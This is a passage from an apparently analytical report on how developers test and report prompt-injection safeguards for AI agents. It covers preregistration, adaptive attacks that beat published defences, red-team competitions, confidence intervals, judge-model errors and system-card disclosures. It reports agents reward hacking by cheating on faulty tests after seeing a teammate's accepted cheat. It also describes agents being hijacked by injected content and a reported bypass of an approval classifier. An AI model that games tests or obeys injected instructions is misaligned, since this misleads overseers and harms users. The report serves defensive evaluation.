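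The plan limited what the researchers could say about each prediction but left them freer to decide what the failures meant. They concluded that none of the seven failed tests reversed a main claim. Three results went in the predicted direction but fell short of the prediction, two effects were stronger than predicted, and two gates that checked for harm worked less well than expected. That reading seems fair, and readers can dispute it because the paper lists every miss. The researchers also disclosed that they froze three later sets of predictions after seeing related outcomes. A safeguard test would leave less room for interpretation if its plan specified beforehand what would follow from a failure, as the browser company's release rule does.

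*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 registered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. In one experiment, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

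Before each experiment, Vaid committed a protocol to the project repository. It fixed the design, sample size, primary outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and it gave a range for each predicted result. Vaid dated any amendments and recorded the reasons. In the first experiment, only 78 percent of the submissions flagged by the cheating detector were real cheats. Vaid revised the detector, and in the next six experiments at least 99 percent were. The primary outcome counted a cheat only if a second reader, a language model that didn't know the experimental condition, confirmed it. This limited the effect of false alarms.

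Vaid also pooled the experiments to estimate how much an accepted cheat raised the odds of cheating. One method gave a factor of 119 and another gave 63. Vaid planned this analysis after the experiments but before fitting the first pooled model, and says that only the tests within each experiment are confirmatory. Both factors are so large that the choice of method doesn't affect the conclusion, but it would matter if the result were close to a release limit.

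Vaid doesn't state in the main text how many of the predictions held, and will release the protocols only with the published article. Until then, readers have to rely on Vaid's account of what the plans contained. A public hash of each protocol would have avoided this without revealing the contents early.

### Objections to registering the plan

Horton and colleagues think that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make it easier to search for a good result, and compares AI experiments with meta-analyses, which combine the results of published studies. Reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing, yet medical researchers widely support registering meta-analyses because analysts have so much freedom to select studies and outcomes. Horton and colleagues have a stronger case when readers can cheaply repeat the test themselves,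 as they often can with an open model and public prompts. But hardly anyone outside the browser company can run its filter on its secret scenarios.

A company can also run the test privately and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro admits that dishonest researchers can always lie, and relies on pilot disclosure and an auditable record to make lying riskier. That may be enough for academics, whose careers depend on their reputations, but it protects less when a launch worth millions of dollars depends on the result. New scenarios from outsiders work better because they don't depend on the company being honest about earlier runs.

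Registration need not prevent discovery. A student in Hofman and colleagues' study worried that the form would have prevented an earlier piece of useful work, then realised that the work had been exploratory and would not have needed registering. In *Masked Erosion*, the researchers developed one of their main explanations after a registered prediction failed to replicate, and registration may even have helped by putting that failure on record. Registration does take time, though, so a small team might reasonably register only the test on which it will base a release.

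Vaccaro disagrees with those who think open code is enough, partly because reviewers with deadlines and outside researchers who pay for every run are unlikely to try dozens of alternative settings. The original researcher already knows which settings were tried and can list them. The case for relying on open code is even weaker for safeguards, since a company is unlikely to publish the filter that attackers want to beat.

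A registered plan may be out of date within weeks, because the browser company may update its filter every fortnight and a result for version 2.3 is weak evidence about version 2.6. But results from unregistered tests go out of date just as fast. The plan can list the events that end its validity, such as a new model, a new filter or a change in the default settings. Most of it can then be reused in the next registration. Because writing 1,000 new scenarios is expensive, the company might register a small test for routine updates and a full one for major releases. Hofman and colleagues expect registration to matter less where new data keep arriving, because overoptimistic results will eventually come to light, but for a browser agent some of those new data would be customers' losses.

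### Declaring assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a different discipline, in which developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests and outside experts review the justifications. If the experts find them inadequate, regulators could halt development. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is chiefly concerned with catastrophic risks, but the main assumptions they identify also apply to the browser agent. The company has to assume that it has thought of every important way to attack the agent, that success in a mock shop predicts success in a real one, and that its testers got as much harm out of the agent as real attackers could.

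This proposal addresses a weakness of registration, which is that a company can follow a registered plan perfectly while testing the wrong thing. But it doesn't stop a developer from writing convincing assumptions after seeing the results and publishing only the most flattering of five tests. It may also be too strict. Barnett and Thiergart say many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, particularly for systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. They think justification may be possible for misuse by people, which is closer to prompt injection.

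The browser company could easily combine the two proposals by adding a line for assumptions to its plan and asking the outside evaluator to review it before the test. If the line reads "Real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the firm that wrote the scenarios", readers will know which assumption to question first.

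## Testing against attackers who adapt and calculating what gets through

The hardest objection to registering a safeguard test is that real attackers adapt. Once the browser company's filter is in use, people will see what it blocks and rewrite their pages until something gets through. A list that the company locked in March can't include attacks invented in April in response to the filter.

Researchers call an attack adaptive if someone developed it against the particular safeguard under test. Nobody can write the text of such attacks into a plan beforehand, which is a good reason not to rely on a registered list of attacks. The company can still register the attackers' skill, access, time, budget and goals, and the point at which they stop.

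### Registering the attackers

The company's plan gave each of its 1,000 scenarios a single run, which shows nothing about an attacker who fails and tries again. Suppose the company adds a smaller test in which people write each attack after seeing how the last one went. A scenario now consists of a job for the agent, a place where the attacker can write, and a harmful act to aim for. The extra lines in the plan might be these:

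| Item | Entry in the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers | Ten testers from an outside firm, each with at least two years' experience of prompt injection |
| Access | A description of how the filter works and, after each attempt, the agent's actions and whether the filter blocked the page; no access to the filter's code or scores |
| Goals | 200 scenarios, each with one harmful act at severity level two or above |
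| Assignment | The firm assigns scenarios to testers at random |
| Budget | Ten attempts and at most two hours per scenario, with any software the testers like |
| Stopping rule | Testers use all ten attempts, even after a success, and nobody adds scenarios |
| Record | The test software logs every attempt, including abandoned ones |

Test results depend heavily on how much access the attacker has. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports breaking several filters with a search program that received each filter's confidence score after every try. A criminal attacking a commercial product might never see that score. The paper assumes, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. That assumption suits testing a claim that a filter is secure, but an estimate of residual harm needs test attackers who resemble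 real ones. Readers can judge the resemblance only if the plan describes the test attackers' access.

Random assignment matters because attackers who choose their own targets spread their effort unevenly. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest for human attackers. In one challenge, attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3 percent of the time without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8 percent of the time with it. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or because attackers reused what they had learned on the unprotected one, rather than because the filter helped them.

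The stopping rule prevents testers and the company from biasing the success rate by choosing when the test ends. If testers could quit after their first success, the success rate per attempt would depend on when they quit. The company might end the test just after a week with few successful attacks if it were allowed to stop early.

### How much fixed attack lists miss

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 percent for most of the defences. The table gives some results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle mail, travel and office tasks. The fixed attack comes with the benchmark, and the adaptive search could make up to 800 tries per scenario.

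| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Tested only with the fixed attack, MELON and PIGuard would have looked perfect. The search did better partly because it had many more tries than the fixed attack. But when it succeeded, it typically needed only about 20 tries against MELON and 46 against PIGuard, which a real attacker could easily make.

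The fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios. A company could have added a useless filter to that model, run the fixed attack and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero.

Human contestants did better than the search program. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded on 69 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had one attempt. The best single contestant to try all 29 succeeded on 75 percent.

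These results don't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside content, because attacks on those designs would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit fewer tasks, and an agent that has to read a page before deciding what to do next can't easily use them.

A larger public competition gave similar evidence about models without filters. The security firm Gray Swan ran it for three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, helped with the analysis and notes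 in its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that every model failed at least once.

Outsiders wrote the attacks, but the organisers had already decided most of what the browser company's plan would contain. For each scenario, the organisers specified where the attacker could write, what the attacker could see, which harmful act to aim for and how to judge success.

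Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. People attacking Opus 4.5 directly had broken it in 13 of 37 scenarios, but the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, had a 0 percent success rate on it. A tester who used only those attacks would have found no vulnerabilities in Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44 to 81 percent on the other models. The strength of a test that uses a fixed list of attacks therefore depends on how hard it was to break the model they were developed against.

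Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but they may have more time, more money or several turns to work on the agent, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

### Rates per attempt and per scenario

Suppose the browser company's testers make all 2,000 attempts with the filter on and succeed 40 times, as follows:

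| Successes in ten attempts | Scenarios | Total successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 176 | 0 |
| One | 16 | 16 |
| Two | 4 | 8 |
| Four | 4 | 16 |

The success rate is 2 percent per attempt (40 out of 2,000) and 12 percent per scenario (24 out of 200). The company needs the 2 percent rate because its primary outcome is harmful acts per 1,000 attacked sessions. Its monthly estimate also assumed that rate. The 12 percent rate matters to a customer facing a determined attacker, because the attacker can send ten e-mails as easily as one.

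The average may still understate the harm from attackers who learn. In four scenarios, the testers succeeded four times out of ten. The true rate in those scenarios is probably a little lower, since these were the highest of 200 results, but an attacker who found one of those weaknesses would keep using it. The report should therefore show the full table of results as well as the average.

The plan also has to define what counts as an attempt. In Gray Swan's competition, contestants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2 percent. Dividing by only the 67,634 submitted attempts would have given 12.8 percent.

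Their definition of success was also narrow. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful act and hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the act in about 16 percent of attempts, nearly twice its published success rate of 8.5 percent. Concealment is worth measuring, but a customer whose agent sends away their mail is harmed even if the agent admits it.

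### Why attempts need grouping

The simplest confidence interval for the browser test treats all 2,000 attempts as independent. The standard error, which measures how far the observed rate would typically stray from the true one, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0031

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.4 to 2.6 percent.

The company can instead treat each scenario as one observation, with a rate of 0, 10, 20 or 40 percent. The standard deviation of those 200 rates is 6.65 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is

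6.65 / √200 ≈ 0.47 percentage points

This gives an interval from about 1.1 to 2.9 percent.

The wider interval is right because the company wants to know about attacks beyond these 200 scenarios, and running one scenario ten times mostly gives information about that scenario. If four scenarios had succeeded every time and the other 196 never had, the total would still be 40 successes, but nine of every ten runs would have added no information. The company would effectively have 4 successes in 200 trials, with an exact interval of about 0.5 to 5 percent.

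The company's results are less extreme, but its successes still clearly cluster by scenario. If every attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, about 37 scenarios would have had at least one success, and a scenario with four would almost never occur. Instead, 24 scenarios had at least one success, and four of those had four each. Because of this clustering, the company's 2,000 attempts provide about as much information as 890 independent ones.

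*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that grouped standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations. In Gray Swan's competition, the published interval for agents that operate a computer screen runs from 2.96 to 3.31 percent, although there were only eight scenarios for such agents. An interval that narrow appears to have been calculated as if the attempts were independent.

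The outcomes of one person's attempts may also be correlated. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack in the competition that worked across several scenarios with little change, and four of the five each came from a single contestant. The browser company should check whether one or two of its ten testers produced most of the successes. If so, even the grouped interval is too narrow.

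*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against calculating confidence intervals as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. The company's 200 scenarios are near that limit. A smaller test would need another method, which the plan should name.

### What persistence adds

Figures for real models also show that attempts aren't independent. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, an automated attacker hid instructions where an agent operating a computer screen would find them. With extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. When the attacker had 200 attempts at each goal, it achieved 78.6 percent of the goals at least once. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been

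1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰

This is effectively 100 percent. Independent attempts would have exceeded 78.6 percent by the eighth try. The attacker also refined its method as it went, which should have made later attempts better. Some goals must therefore have been far harder than others, and a single average doesn't show this.

The figures for 200 attempts are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so the test probably had only 14 goals, of which the attacker achieved 11. An exact confidence interval for 11 out of 14 runs from about 49 to 95 percent. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 9.7 percent for one attempt and 57.1 percent for 200, and the latter would be 8 goals out of 14. The safeguards cut the one-attempt rate by nearly half but the 200-attempt rate by only about a quarter. Anthropic says real attacks would probably succeed less often, because the test used a strong attacker and simplified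 scenarios.

The browser tests in the same document used many more scenarios, 389, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards or extended reasoning, the older Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 5.06 percent of attempts and at least once in 16.2 percent of scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, it would have failed at least once in about 40 percent of scenarios. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a separate Gray Swan benchmark had a success rate of 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after a hundred. If those attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38 percent after ten, which is fairly close to the reported figure, but 99 percent after a hundred.

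A company therefore can't use tests of one attempt per scenario to calculate how often a persistent attacker would succeed. It has to measure that rate by testing repeated attempts, and it should state in its plan the numbers of attempts for which it will report the rate.

### What zero successes show

When no attack succeeds, the usual formula gives an interval from zero to zero, which is plainly wrong. The upper bound in the company's release rule still works. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5 percent gives the bound:

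*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/*n*, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which nobody suffered a particular harm, and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for that harm. Readers of a safeguard test should likewise ask how good the attackers were.

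Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the company's programming agent that it commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

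Anthropic's announcement gives no interval for its result of zero successes in 720 attempts. The upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4 percent if all the attempts were independent, and about 4 percent if only the 72 scenarios were. The best figure probably lies between these, and would be about 0.9 percent with as much bunching as in the browser example. But nobody can estimate the bunching from a test without any successes, so a cautious plan would use 4 percent.

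The choice of attacks is a bigger problem than the interval. Trajectory Labs developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode. With auto mode and all other safeguards off, they succeeded against the newer Claude models only 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop. The attacks weren't weak in general, since 19 percent of them worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran without restrictions. The test is therefore only weak evidence that auto mode helps, though it is decent evidence that these Claude models resist this kind of attack.

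Later that August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting past auto mode in three or four runs out of five. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger himself called these samples small. Willison (2026) accepted that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. Rehberger's result and the earlier upper bound can both be right, because an upper bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

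Another outside firm, Apollo Research, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded against the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Apollo had kept back. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic also says that the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, but that figure includes the attacks its engineers had worked from. The rate on the unseen attacks alone would have been a better estimate.

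Many attempts can also cover very few scenarios. In June 2026, Willison described a challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get one agent to leak a secret by sending it e-mail. All of them failed. If the attempts had been independent, the upper bound would be 0.05 percent. But they all involved the same agent, instructions and goal, so the challenge is a sample of one scenario, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 95 percent. Willison rightly says that the result is no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

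The formula also tells a company how many scenarios it needs:

| To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below | Independent scenarios needed, all without a success |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To show with 95 percent confidence that attacks succeed in less than 1 percent of scenarios, the company needs 299 different scenarios without a failure, or 473 if one attack succeeds. Running 72 scenarios a hundred times each would not be a substitute. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3 percent.

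The company also needs more scenarios if it allows itself several tests. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula for zero events that, unlike the rule of three, works at any confidence level. With ten tests, the browser company would need a confidence level of 99.5 percent. At that level, it would have to run 528 scenarios without a successful attack to put the upper bound on the attack success rate below 1 percent.

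### When the judge is wrong

The language model that grades severity in the browser test may mistake a nuisance for a serious harm or the reverse. The calculations so far have treated the judge's verdict on every run as correct.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real harms that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless runs that it clears:

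true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 90 percent of real harms. The measured rate of 2 percent could then mean any of these:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.2% |
| 99.5% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 98% | 0% |

When harm is rare, a few false alarms matter a great deal. A judge that correctly clears 98 percent of harmless runs would still produce about 40 false alarms in 2,000 of them, as many as the total number of successes the company counted.

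The company has to estimate both properties from a calibration set, a sample of runs that people have also judged. If the judge correctly clears all 100 harmless runs in the set, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 percent by the rule of three, which is more than enough to explain the entire result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets make corrected rates and their intervals unstable. It also finds that checks can reveal a poor judge without fully correcting the results.

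A judge model can agree with people on most tasks and still miss harms. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government testing bodies compared two judge models with human annotators by calculating a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which the judge and the human disagreed about pass or fail. In the browser test, a judge that never flagged anything would have a discrepancy rate of about 2 percent and miss every harm. The annotators could also see the judge models' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

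Adaptive attacks make judging even harder. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker sometimes learned to earn a high score without achieving the harmful goal, so they checked the successful attacks by hand. In their human contest, the automatic scoring sometimes failed, and people ruled on appeals. Appeals were probably better at correcting missed successes than false ones, since contestants had little reason to appeal a win. A judge's error rates on ordinary runs may not hold when someone is trying to fool it, so the calibration set should come from the attack runs.

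The browser company's easiest remedy is to have people read all 40 flagged runs, which removes the false alarms. They should also read a random sample of the other 1,960. If they read 300 of those and find no missed harm, up to about 1 percent of the unflagged runs could still contain one. That would add roughly 20 harmful acts and raise the rate from 2 to 3 percent, which is the company's limit for release. The plan should set the sample size, hide the judge's verdicts from the readers, and require them to read every run if they find even one missed harm.

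## Reporting what safeguards miss

Once the browser company has its results, it must decide what to publish. AI developers usually report such tests in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and nine of those pages cover prompt injection. Other developers have published much less on the subject.

### How much developers publish

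VentureBeat compared Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, with the nearest equivalents from three other companies:

| Company and model | Prompt-injection test | Settings covered | Shows the effect of repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | An outside benchmark, an automated attacker and an internal browser test | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Yes |
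| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | An internal test with known attacks | Connectors to outside services | No, a single score |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None published | None | No |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | AgentDojo's tasks | No |

VentureBeat noted that Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and described improvements over earlier models in resisting prompt injection, but gave no absolute success rates for the attacks. Customers therefore couldn't tell what share of attacks still got through.

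In August 2026, OpenAI published an update on indirect attacks, which reach the agent through e-mails, web pages and other material it reads. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, their average success rates were 3.77, 3.32 and 2.94 percent for the three versions of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05 percent of the time.

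The direct attacks behind that last figure came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, whose injections OpenAI had used to train GPT-5.6. The figure shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers who work differently.

In October, OpenAI published an update on two newer models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol was 99.99 percent robust to direct attacks and 97.13 percent robust to indirect ones. About 1 in 10,000 direct attacks therefore succeeded, compared with about 287 in 10,000 indirect attacks, and the indirect rate matters far more for a browser agent.

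An average can also hide where an agent fails. If OpenAI had tested ten settings equally often, Sol could have scored 97.13 percent with attacks succeeding 0.5 percent of the time in nine of them and about 24 percent of the time in the tenth. The average would badly mislead a customer who used the agent only in the tenth setting.

### What Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1, a general-release model, on 1 September 2026. It also offers the same model to vetted users, with looser safeguards, as Mythos 5.1. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable as possible cyber or biology misuse, an older Claude model may answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

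The coding and computer-use tests compare the agent with and without probes, which inspect what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it. The browser test compares the agent with and without auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block the agent's actions.

| Test | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Scenarios with a success, off | Scenarios with a success, on |
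| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and 10 in the browser test.

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario. For Claude Opus 5, the probes cut the rate per attempt from 91 to 18 percent, but the attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios with or without them. Readers need both measures to see that the probes would help a lot against someone who sends one malicious file and moves on, but very little against someone who can try 200 times.

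Publishing only the results without safeguards could also lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. With extended thinking on, the stronger attacker succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 5 when the probes were off (19 percent of the time), but least often against Fable 5.1 when they were on.

The choice of attacker mattered even more. On the same 40 scenarios, with thinking on and no probes, the older attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68 percent of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93 percent. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test because Gray Swan, which built it, trained it on the same scenarios used in the test. Few real attackers could practice on the exact task a customer will give the agent. But anyone who saw only the 2.68 percent figure would have thought Opus 5 much harder to attack than it was.

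### When one safeguard weakens another

The card also shows why testers should attack the whole product instead of the model alone. In the coding test with the older attacker, the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 95 percent of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77 percent of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

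The browser test had the same problem on a smaller scale. Sessions fell back to an older model in about 16 percent of attempts, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 12 percent of attempts with a fallback and about 1 percent of the rest. The scenarios that set off the classifier may already have been more dangerous, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap.

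The fallback is a likely cause, though, given Opus 4.8's results in its own browser test. Attackers had ten tries at each of 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, and VentureBeat reported that they hijacked the agent about 31 percent of the time before safeguards engaged. A classifier meant to prevent misuse of Fable 5.1 was therefore switching some customers to a model that was easier to hijack. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check their own controls for this kind of risk. If Anthropic had tested Fable 5.1 without the fallback, its figures would have looked better but would not have described the system customers use.

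In the browser test, auto mode stopped these attacks too. Anthropic adds that the configuration without safeguards doesn't exist in the product it tested, where the probes are always on. It also checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. The report on the browser company's filter should include the same kind of detail.

### What the card leaves out

Anthropic's prompt-injection tables have no confidence intervals, although the same card gives margins of error for its tests on election questions. For the browser test, readers can only estimate a range. Attacks succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64 percent), spread over 10 of the 110 scenarios. The standard error, grouped by scenario, is smallest if the successes were spread as evenly as possible across those 10. It is then about 0.8 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about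 1.1 to 4.2 percent. It is largest if attacks succeeded every time in two scenarios and once in most of the other eight. It is then about 1.3 points, which gives an interval of about 0.1 to 5.2 percent.

Opus 5's rate in the same test was 2.09 percent, so the card gives no good reason to think that either model is safer in a browser without safeguards. Anthropic says the same about computer use, noting that two successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and five on Opus 5 are too few to distinguish the models. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios, which puts an upper bound of about 2.7 percent on the share of scenarios in which attacks like those tested would succeed.

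Successive cards are also hard to compare. The Decoder reported that attackers beat Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan benchmark, but the Fable 5.1 card gives Opus 5 a rate of 4.8 percent. Between the two reports, Anthropic stopped reporting results for some older models that contestants had targeted, because the attacks were tailored to them. That let it use more data, adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The new results also include fallbacks. Anthropic disclosed all this, and the changes seem reasonable. On the same attacks, the rate fell by nearly four-fifths, from 4.8 percent for Opus 5 to 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1, but a reader who used the old figure for Opus 5 would conclude that it had only halved.

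Anthropic announced that it would use the stronger attacker for its primary coding benchmark from now on, which makes it harder to go back to the older attacker if the next model does badly. This falls well short of a registered plan, because Anthropic didn't commit to a number of scenarios or a passing score. The prompt-injection section also describes no plan registered before the tests.

The 110 browser environments were new to the model because Anthropic never used them in training, but testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker had already practised on the test scenarios. This makes those tests harsher, so they are suitable for finding weaknesses but not for predicting how often attacks will succeed on new tasks.

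Both companies have since published newer cards, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), so either company may have changed its practice.

### A weakness fixed before release

SecureBio, an independent group that tests AI models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The group's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a safeguard that failed and was then repaired, and gives dates.

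OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers that block them. On 26 October, SecureBio received access to several variants, including one with the biology classifiers switched off. One of its tests asks an agent to get around the screening that companies use to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test even without the classifiers, but the new variant refused 2.1 percent.

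SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and on 6 November it received updated versions.

| Configuration | Share of requests refused at first | Share refused after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full production safeguards | 100% | 100% |
| Biology classifiers off | 2.1% | 100% |

A report that gave only the top row would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that one of the two layers was almost entirely missing. SecureBio points out that a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and that OpenAI might turn them off for trusted users. FAR.AI's researchers make a similar argument for testing models both before and after mitigation.

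The 2.1 percent refusal rate is an imperfect measure of harm. In some runs counted as non-refusals, the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the rest. SecureBio considers this less risky in the immediate case but warns that the same help might work with a dangerous sequence. Some of the 97.9 percent of requests that the model didn't refuse may therefore have produced nothing usable, although a version of the model with no biological safeguards scored 69.8 percent on the task.

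The final 100 percent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI knew by then which task its model had failed. The second test shows that OpenAI fixed the behaviour SecureBio had found. But a model can learn to refuse one kind of request and still help with a similar one, and checking for that would require new tasks.

### Which result should come first

A registered report should lead with the residual harm of the version customers will get, because that is what they need to know. For Astra, that means the refusal rate with production safeguards on. The report should then give the first result for the variant without classifiers, followed by what OpenAI changed and the result of the retest.

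The browser company should lead with a test of the repaired filter on new scenarios. If it led with the first registered result, the failure of a filter that no customer will use, most readers would misunderstand the risk they face. But the first result is the only one the developer couldn't have prepared for, and a developer who always leads with the repaired version might come to treat the registered test as a rehearsal. If the company has retested the repaired filter only on the old scenarios, it should lead with the original failure and describe the repair as unconfirmed.

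Suppose the company's plan allowed two full tests and divided the 5 percent error rate between them. The opening of its report might read:

> With filter version 2.4 on, 16 of 1,000 attack runs ended in a serious harm. We are 97.5 percent confident that the true rate for attacks like these is below 26 per 1,000. Our registered limit for release was 30 per 1,000. The first version we tested, 2.3, failed, with 41 of 1,000 runs ending in a serious harm, mostly because the filter ignored text in image captions. We fixed this and tested version 2.4 on 1,000 new scenarios. With the filter off, 290 of those scenarios ended in a serious harm. The filter blocked 11 of 2,000 harmless sessions.

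The company should then give the table of harms by severity, the results for repeated attempts, and links to the plan and its amendments. Readers will already have learned from the first paragraph what gets through, and from the second that the company needed two tries.

### Audit cards and evaluation cards

Readers can't judge from the opening paragraphs how far to trust the testers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes a standard form to help them do so. It covers who the auditors were, what they set out to examine, their methods, their access and resources, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the auditors' access to the model.

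SecureBio discloses much of this for Astra. It lists the variants it could test and the dates it received them, which show that it had 18 days between first access and its final report. It took advice from OpenAI on getting the most out of the models but kept control of the methods. Its full report checks the assessment against AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators.

The evaluation cards that Reuel and colleagues propose describe the test more than the tester, and include a place to record preregistration. The browser company could use both formats, with the outside firm that wrote the attacks completing the audit card. The company could still open its report with the relative reduction, so the plan also has to specify which result comes first.

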